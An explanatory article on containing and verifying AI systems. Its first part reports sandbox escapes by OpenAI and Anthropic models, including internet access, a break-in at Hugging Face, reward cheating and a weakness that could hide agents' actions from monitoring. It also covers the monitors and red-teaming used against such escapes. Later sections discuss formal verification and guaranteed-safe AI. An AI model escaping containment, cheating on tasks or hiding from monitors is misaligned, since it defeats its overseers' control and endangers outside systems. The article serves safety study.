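OpenAI stopped work several times. Right after the July breach, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results. That pause lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. After the September breach, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

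Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Later in the year it delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but it said this decision had nothing to do with any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

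### Anthropic's extra layers

Anthropic concluded that it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. It added a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger sandboxes.

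Outside testers now have to follow similar rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's server, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't complete a task as intended often looks for another way.

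Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as orders. If somebody leaves a connection open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, while "You should not access the internet" still applies. This improvement is easy to make, but it works only if the model obeys.

To find out whether faulty training could produce such behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents, though Anthropic suspects that it contributed.

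Better training would make a breach less likely, but developers would still need to check whether the training had worked. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such misalignment, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI rebuilt its research systems so that compromising one component should not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two layers of containment. Sandboxes run inside virtual machines, which separate a program from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter around them cuts off the whole cluster. OpenAI now says companies should train their most advanced models without live internet access.

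OpenAI then set teams of its own models to attack these barriers. According to a statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents escaped sandboxes, reached the internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI fixed the faults the agents found, including misconfigured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and resumed training on 1 October.

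OpenAI added that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that nobody found. The Straits Times reports that during an earlier pilot review, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several further weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

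Because a barrier may fail, OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word fragment and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models themselves.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. It also reports that when OpenAI replayed its records of the July breach, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The September result is the stronger evidence, because OpenAI already knew what had happened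 in July when it expanded the system.

Offline training is possible because a model can practise on copies of websites and services. Once employees or customers use the model for work, it often needs the real internet, company messages and code. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment and system-level controls at that stage, so containment is weakest when the model is most useful. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model pushed ahead without asking for permission and sometimes reached for outside tools even when this might be unsafe. A sandbox does little to prevent this behaviour when users have given the model access to those tools.

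### What a containment safety case must contain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

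The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main recommendations. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and attack their own sandboxes. They should also keep unalterable records of what agents did, and a live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically.

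OpenAI's recommendations and the year's breaches suggest what the containment part of the case has to establish. Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model on hacking exercises and claims that the model will not affect any computer outside the sandbox. The case must specify the model, its tools and the computers that count as outside, then list every service the model could reach, including shared ones such as a store of downloaded web pages. This list may be incomplete because nobody has a reliable way to find every channel, as Lampson conceded in 1973.

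The case also needs evidence that each barrier holds against a model as capable as the one inside. OpenAI recommends attacking the barriers with saved versions of the model from the training run. The tests have to continue throughout training, because a barrier that stopped an earlier version may not stop a more capable one. A proof about the sandbox's kernel could replace some of these tests, and it would stay valid as the model improved.

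Evidence about the design is no use if the real machines have different settings, as Anthropic's incidents showed, so the laboratory has to check the settings before each run. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises similar advice from three US agencies, which published ten voluntary practices on 16 October. The agencies say that after an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work before restarting any agent.

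A case that relies on several barriers must also show that one mistake cannot open them all. If two barriers each fail in 1 run out of 100 and their failures are independent, both fail in about 1 run out of 10,000. But if the same wrong setting opens both, they fail together in 1 run out of 100.

If the barriers fail, the laboratory has to stop the model before it does serious harm. OpenAI's figures suggest this could take about an hour. In the replay of the July breach, the alert came after about 30 minutes. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the run. Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November, can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a command. An hour would have been fast enough in July, but it would be too slow for an agent that needed only ten minutes to publish harmful software or copy a password.

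Somebody also has to judge whether the argument is good enough. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each case, any of whom could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take it seriously. But they still work for a company that loses time whenever it stops training. The US agencies recommend independent auditors as well.

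Such vetoes can cause a laboratory to lose ground to its competitors. InfoCom reports that, in a later proposal, OpenAI described its pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards that would require every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed a set capability threshold. It has not said how anyone would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would have.

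## Proofs about the neural network itself

A sandbox offers little protection once operators give the model real access, and none if somebody copies the model to another machine. A proof about the neural network itself would hold on any machine that runs the network correctly. It could also rule out harm that a sandbox has to let through. For example, Moon and Varshney's boundary cannot stop an agent from writing a false report, but a network that provably never lied would not write one. Researchers can prove some useful properties of small networks, but they cannot prove that a network is honest.

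### The collision-avoidance networks

A neural network is a long calculation. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. The networks in the best-known early proofs use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

Those networks belonged to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype's 45 networks took up less than 3 megabytes and replaced a table of advice that took up more than 2 gigabytes. Testers had checked the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice in an encounter that nobody simulated. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore set out to prove properties that hold for every input in a given range.

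Each network has 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs include the distance to the other aircraft, and its five outputs score "clear of conflict" and four possible turns. Two of the properties state that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved both properties for all 42 networks they tested, in about 11 hours of computing.

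The proofs are slow because each ReLU has two cases, one for a positive total and one for a negative. Once a solver has fixed the case for every ReLU, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a ReLU into its two cases only after several failed attempts to find values that fit it. Each split also narrows the possible totals of other neurons. Often, splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs settled the rest.

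Even so, Reluplex took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits to prove one property for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Another property turned out to be stricter than the aircraft needed. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

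### Bounds on a two-neuron network

Newer tools avoid many splits by calculating bounds. Suppose a network takes an input x between −1 and 1, has two hidden neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and outputs y = a + b. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method computes an interval that contains each neuron's possible values. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, since y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the intervals omit the fact that either a or b is always 0.

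Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and b is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and a is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

The engineer can also avoid the split by bounding a and b with straight lines instead of fixed limits. When x is between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1.

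The bounds get looser from layer to layer in a deep network. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason, but finds that they work well in practice. Apart from rounding errors, a loose bound can make a true property impossible to prove but cannot make a false one look proved.

### Results from the 2026 competition

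Researchers compare their tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results, which show how much the tools have improved. Three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, including one on which Reluplex had run out of time.

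The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks. Parameters are the learned numbers in a network.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
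| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters alone does not determine how hard a proof is. VGG16 is by far the largest network, but there were only 18 questions about it, and some allowed just one pixel of the image to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner left more than a third of the questions about them unanswered. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain several kinds of curved function, whereas a ReLU consists of two straight pieces. The competition's transformers were shallower and narrower than usual to make them easier to verify. Llama-3.2-3B, the small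 language model that Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned, has roughly 40,000 times as many parameters as these transformers.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions in one benchmark. This may be a real advance, but we can't tell from this benchmark, because the benchmark's creators had removed most images with counterexamples. A tool that answered "proved" every time would also have scored 200. On other benchmarks, the organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers.

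Such errors matter because the verifier is part of the trusted base. The organisers rejected 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, because they were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. They rejected none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply proof certificates, which would remove the tools from the trusted base.

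Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One benchmark uses networks that sort small photographs into ten classes and were trained to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel. One classified 57 per cent of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it withstood such changes for 35 per cent of the photographs. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of the same photographs correctly.

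### From images to language

The competition includes classifiers that sort sentences about medical questions, or about whether the user is talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers generated variations of each sentence and used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the resulting points and asked whether the classifier gave the right answer everywhere inside it.

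This kind of proof covers infinitely many points, but many of them don't correspond to any real sentence. A user may also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

Other researchers work on the language model itself. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops methods for BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are old and small by current standards. The methods are meant to prove that part of a network does the same thing throughout a set of similar inputs, rather than show what it does on a single sentence. In tests on BERT-tiny, a set shaped to fit paraphrases of a sentence revealed differences between two parts of the network that the usual box-shaped set of small changes could not.

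*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee, a bound on the probability of a rare unsafe output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for links between transformers and simpler mathematical machines that are easier to analyse. None of this work comes close to a proof that a leading language model will behave well.

### No formula for deception

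Faster verifiers would still need something to prove. Most proofs about image classifiers concern robustness, which is easy to write down. Let x be an image and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. The network is robust at x if

class(x′) = class(x) for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

In the vision-transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, or one brightness level. Everything in the formula is a number that a computer can read from the image or calculate with the network.

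The property "the network does not deceive its user" has no accepted formula of this kind. Suppose an agent reports that a payment has gone through when it has not. The report is a mistake if the agent misread the bank's reply, but it may be a lie if the agent read the reply correctly. The text is the same in both cases, so a rule about the text alone cannot distinguish them.

A rule could instead forbid all false reports, but then the specification would have to describe the bank as well as the network. Engineers could also train a detector that reads the network's internal activity and estimates whether the network represents the payment as complete. They could then try to prove that the network never writes "paid" when the detector's reading is "not paid". That is a precise property of the weights, but it rules out lying only if the detector is right about what the network represents,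 which the proof does not establish.

Tegmark and Omohundro want developers to require proof that an AI never lies, but they do not define lying formally. In *Provably safe systems*, they suggest starting with requirements that are easier to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. This is sensible, but proving that a system meets such requirements would not show how to specify honesty.

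### Replacing the network with code

Tegmark and Omohundro would extract what a large neural network has learned and run it as ordinary code with a proof. They consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify directly.

They expect the code to perform as well as the network because they think a network's advantage lies in learning. A small change to a weight usually changes the network's error slightly, so training can improve the network step by step. A small change to a program's text usually breaks the program. Once training has found a good algorithm, this advantage no longer matters.

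People would write the specification with help from AI. AI systems could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. The extraction would rely on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A faulty extraction might make the code less capable, but it would not invalidate the safety proof, because the proof covers the code that actually runs.

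In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a computer could do the extraction. They trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep an internal state between items. Their method converts that state into whole numbers, searches for simple formulas that update those numbers, and writes the result as a Python program.

Binary addition shows why this can work. A network that reads the digits from right to left has to store only whether to carry a 1. The new carry is 1 if the two current digits and the old carry include at least two 1s. Once this rule is written as a program, a mathematician can prove that the program adds numbers of any length, including numbers far longer than any in the training data.

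The extraction method solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs without using the trained networks, solved 30 but failed on 13 that the extraction method solved. The experiment shows that a computer can sometimes recover a useful algorithm from a network without copying human code.

But all the tasks were algorithmic, so a short program existed for each. There may be no short program for translating a novel or recognising sarcasm. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves point out that machine-learned translators outperform anything people know how to code. A Python file that listed a language model's billions of weights and multiplied them in the right order would be ordinary code, but no easier to verify than the network.

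### Compact proofs

Another use of interpretability keeps the network and shortens the proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using very small transformers that read K numbers and return the largest. They wanted to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy.

The most direct proof is to run the network on every possible list and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. If each number is between 0 and 63, there are about 17 million lists of four numbers and more than 10^18 lists of ten.

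Someone who understands the network can write a shorter proof. Roughly speaking, one part of the network gives most attention to the largest number, and another part copies that number to the output. A proof can check each part on small combinations of numbers instead of complete lists. The proof has to assume the worst case for combinations it has not checked, so the accuracy it guarantees may be well below the true accuracy. A shorter proof tends to give a looser bound, but a more accurate explanation of the network allows a tighter bound for the same amount of computing.

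*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a network and an explanation of it, and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is weak but still valid, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that supplied the explanation.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". No explanation accounts for every detail of the weights, and the proof has to assume that all the unexplained parts push the answer in the wrong direction. For example, ten unexplained terms of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 1. Larger networks have many more such terms. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give up the guarantee.

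Even a tight bound on accuracy may not be enough for safety, because an attacker can look for the questions the network gets wrong.

### Is proof the only path to control?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that their approach is the only way to guarantee control of AGI (AI with human-level general intelligence). Besides the argument about finite computers discussed earlier, their main reason is that an intelligent adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs but cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. This reason is more persuasive now that models can often tell when they are being tested. A capable AI trying to get past a safety measure might search for a case in which the measure fails, whereas an aircraft near an ACAS Xu drone does not normally search for the one angle of approach at which the network fails.

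However, the argument supports proofs in general rather than proofs about an AI's inner workings. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also includes hardware that would require a proof before it let a drone fly or a machine synthesise DNA. Such hardware could protect people from an AI that nobody understood. Verified kernels and boundaries already offer a limited version of this protection, while nobody has turned a large language model into verified code.

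Whether proof is the only path also depends on what "controllable" means. If it means a mathematical guarantee, testing and monitoring fail by definition. But a guarantee about the physical world would depend on a model of that world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible and warns that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. A missing rule in the specification seems much more likely to cause a failure than new physics.

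If "controllable" means that the risk is low enough to accept, Tegmark and Omohundro would have to show that no combination of testing, monitoring and containment can make it that low. They show only that these methods can fail. They also say that anyone who proposes another approach must explain in detail how it guarantees success. That is fair, but their own programme does not yet meet this demand, because it has no formula that defines lying and automatic extraction has worked only on small algorithmic tasks.

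## Guaranteed Safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

It may be possible to prove that a particular plan proposed by a large language model is safe, even though nobody can yet prove that the model itself is honest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs for producing such proofs. Seventeen researchers, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio, wrote the paper. In the same year, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to put the idea into practice. ARIA has since cancelled two of the programme's main parts.

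### World model, specification and verifier

An AI system that runs a power grid produces commands, such as "open switch 12". A proof about the commands alone can't show that the lights will stay on, because that also depends on how the grid responds. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore combine three components:

- The world model covers how the grid responds to the AI system's commands.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. For the grid, it could require the probability of a blackout to stay below one in a million per day.
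- The verifier checks whether the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces evidence that other people can audit.

The specification should reflect how much risk society will accept, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is demanding. If the AI system can send messages to engineers, for example, the model has to allow for a misleading message that causes someone to shut down a power station.

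The AI system itself can remain a black box, as it does behind Moon and Varshney's boundary. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of formal verification for AI, considers the weights of a large model intractable to reason about. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, largely agrees but points out that the approach needs a formal model of the system's surroundings, not a proof about those weights. Any neural networks in that formal model would be small.

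### A gatekeeper for the grid

A gatekeeper lets an action through only after the verifier has accepted it. On the grid, this could work as follows:

1. The AI system proposes switch settings for the next hour and supplies a proof certificate.
2. The verifier checks the certificate against the world model and the specification.
3. If the certificate is valid, the gatekeeper sends the settings to the grid. Otherwise a simpler backup controller keeps running it.
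4. A monitor compares measurements from the grid with what the world model allows. If they disagree, the backup controller takes over.

Dalrymple and colleagues include a monitor and a backup in their example of a self-driving car. The proof for the car holds only in the traffic and weather that its model covers.

A backup can also make the proof much easier. In an arrangement Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still return the grid to safety after the next step or two, not that the AI system will keep the grid safe indefinitely. The AI system may then run a power line close to its limit, as long as the backup could reduce the load in time. This works only for harm that a backup can prevent after a warning, and no controller can recall a virus that has already infected people.

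### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models that people can test against scientists' models | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
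| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Logic that uses neural networks to represent some human concepts | An automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | A search that also uses the system's internal states |
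| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | A combination of the two searches above |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

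A strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for formal proofs because people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be as short as a few hundred lines.

The levels in different columns are not equivalent, and a high level in one column doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a Level 9 proof that uses a Level 1 simulator is rigorous, but its result is about a simulator that nobody understands.

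More ambitious specifications also require the world model to cover more. The bank's £100 payment limit is a Level 3 specification that needs no world model. A specification that a new medicine must not harm anyone does need one, because the medicine is poisonous in some possible worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels within one system, with a rigorous model of the equipment and a weaker one of the people who use it.

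### Bounds instead of forecasts

A proof may need only an upper limit on how much electricity a town will use tomorrow, even when nobody can predict the exact amount. Suppose a power line fails above 100 megawatts, and engineers are confident that the town will draw between 60 and 85 through it. The AI system proposes sending another 10 megawatts along the line to a factory. The total will be at most 95, so the gatekeeper allows it.

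If the AI system proposes 20 megawatts, the total could reach 105, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan. The plan might still have been safe, because the town might draw only 70. Engineers call a model like this a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't. They could avoid the rejection by lowering the town's assumed maximum to 78, but a narrower range is more likely to be wrong.

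The model allows any value between 60 and 85 without assigning probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. The proof has to work for every value in that range.

A bound can even cover an unlimited period without a simulation of the future. Britain's grid runs at about 50 hertz. Suppose a controller removes half of any deviation from that frequency every second, while changes in supply and demand add at most 0.1 hertz. If x is the deviation now and x′ is the deviation a second later, then

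|x′| ≤ |x|/2 + 0.1.

If the deviation starts at no more than 0.2 hertz, it will be at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 hertz a second later. The same calculation applies to every later second, so the frequency stays between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz. This argument is a simple example of a barrier certificate, which shows that a system starting in a safe region never leaves it.

Real grids need far more complicated certificates. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's May 2026 plan for the programme, Ammann proposes training neural networks to find these certificates and using a small trusted program to check them.

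Dalrymple and colleagues would handle human behaviour by listing what each person might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. This is reasonable for an electricity grid, where engineers can allow for a customer switching on every appliance at once. It works badly for an AI system that writes reports. If the world model allows readers to do anything, some of the possible reactions will be harmful, and the gatekeeper has to refuse every report. If the model allows only sensible reactions, a persuasive report could make readers react in a way the model excludes.

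An approximation that works well in practice may also lack the error limit that a proof needs. Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulator that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but she notes that nobody has certified a limit on the simulator's error.

Some critics think the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans would have to predict the world reliably, so good enough models must be possible. This argument is weak, because a plan needs only one route to succeed, while a safety proof has to cover every route to harm. They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because people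 can then check the assumptions for mistakes.

### When the model might be wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that an AI grid controller causes a blackout with probability at most one in a million per day, if the world model is right. Engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. If it is wrong, the proof gives no protection, so the calculation has to allow for a certain blackout:

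P(blackout) ≤ 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.010001.

The overall bound is about 1 per cent, 10,000 times the figure in the proof. The true risk may be much lower, because a mistake in the model doesn't always cause a blackout, but the proof provides no evidence of that.

Improving the proof would barely help. If the verifier proved a limit of one in a billion, the overall bound would still be about 1 per cent. To guarantee a risk below one in 10,000, the engineers would have to be more than 99.99 per cent confident in the model. A monitor that caught nine out of ten dangerous errors in time for the backup to take over would lower the bound to about 0.1 per cent, but somebody would have to justify the figure of nine out of ten.

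The risk over a longer period depends on how the model fails. If the same model is either right all year or wrong all year, the bound for the whole year is only slightly higher than for a day, at about 1.04 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that may go wrong at any step, with a probability of at most ε each time. A plan that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model then meets it in reality with a probability of at least

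(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 per cent and each step is a day, this guarantees a 74 per cent chance of safety over 30 days, but less than 3 per cent over a year. Ammann suggests verifying the AI system for a short period and switching it off at the end unless it passes again. This makes each proof easier, but it improves the yearly figure only if the engineers also use the pauses to correct the model.

The estimate that the model has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong comes from experience and judgement, not a proof. It may also be too low for the plans the AI system chooses. If the model overstates the capacity of one power line, plans that use the line heavily will look unusually cheap, and an AI system searching for the cheapest permitted plan will tend to pick one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem with specifications, where an easily measured substitute for "harm" may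 stop matching real harm once an AI system optimises against it.

### Dickson on modelling biology

In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson accepts that formal verification works for software. Engineers used it to check that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

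Dickson's main example is DNA screening. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that approves a sequence for manufacture only after verifying that its risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

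In her 2025 reply, Ammann says the screen could answer the narrower question of whether the virus can enter a human cell at all. A computer would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model how the two interact within a tiny patch of membrane. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein, the computer would make 30,000 comparisons instead of simulating a body. The screen would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Ammann would address this by developing antibodies against the risky fragments, but she concedes that the whole scheme is too hard for current technology.

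Her reply shows that a safety guarantee need not involve a simulated body, but not that anyone can prove the narrower claim. A program that usually predicts correctly whether two proteins bind is not enough, because the screen must never miss a dangerous pair. The list of interactions must also be complete. Influenza viruses, for example, attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so a check that modelled only proteins would miss them.

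Dickson's objection therefore still applies as a limit on what the proof covers. He points out that someone could use a gene-editing tool to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells, without a virus. A virus that destroys wheat would also pass a test that checks only for human infection. A 1 per cent bound like the one for the grid would be of little use here, because a single dangerous sequence could start an epidemic.

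### Measuring the world

A perfect model would still need accurate data about the present. Dickson gives the example of a map of about a millionth of a human brain, which Google scientists completed in 2024. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would need 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann answers that exact starting data matters only for exact predictions. The grid's engineers had to know that the town would draw no more than 85 megawatts, but not who would switch on a kettle. This answer is good wherever people can reliably limit the range of the quantities that matter. Bad measurements can still make the limit wrong, but a monitor may detect the error.

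The objection still holds where the outcome depends on what particular people think. Ammann herself considers the approach unsuitable for problems that depend on individuals' actions, unless their behaviour averages out over a large group. She also doubts that it can produce safe chatbots, because nobody could formally specify safety for something as open-ended as conversation. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and research processes that scientists understand well. These uses are valuable but exclude much of what people now do with AI.

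### Matching the proof to the machine

Suppose a company delivers a DNA synthesiser with a valid safety proof. The customer can check the proof on a laptop, but can't check whether the machine's circuits match the ones in the proof. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't even see the machine. Dickson concludes that proofs about deployed systems would need continuous physical inspections, with access to the hardware and the code. He expects AI companies to resist this, and warns that such access would create its own security risks.

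Ammann proposes using cryptography to confirm that a certificate belongs to a specified system and that nobody has changed it since. Special hardware could enforce the match. This works well for code, because a computer can compare the program it is about to run with the one in the proof. For physical machines, Ammann concedes that people must also trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

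This objection largely holds. In 2026, Ammann still lists among the programme's open problems how someone who did not produce a proof can know that it applies to the system in question. Anthropic's sandbox incidents involved a similar mismatch between the intended environment and the real one.

Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He expected it to speed up proofs, but not to help with the harder work of writing models and specifications until systems were already superhuman. Ammann replied that AI assistants could draft models and look for counterexamples while people audited the result. ARIA's programme came to depend heavily on this kind of help.

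### The original plan

ARIA published its first plan in early 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. The agency wanted to demonstrate gatekeepers in business and safety-critical work, and so build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only with a gatekeeper in place.

The first of the programme's three parts was to build the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's website, lists 22 theory projects that had to jointly define languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. In early 2025, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised another £14.2 million for developers to turn the theory into usable software.

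For the second part, ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning systems that would use these tools. The organisation had to meet strict governance and security standards. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals.

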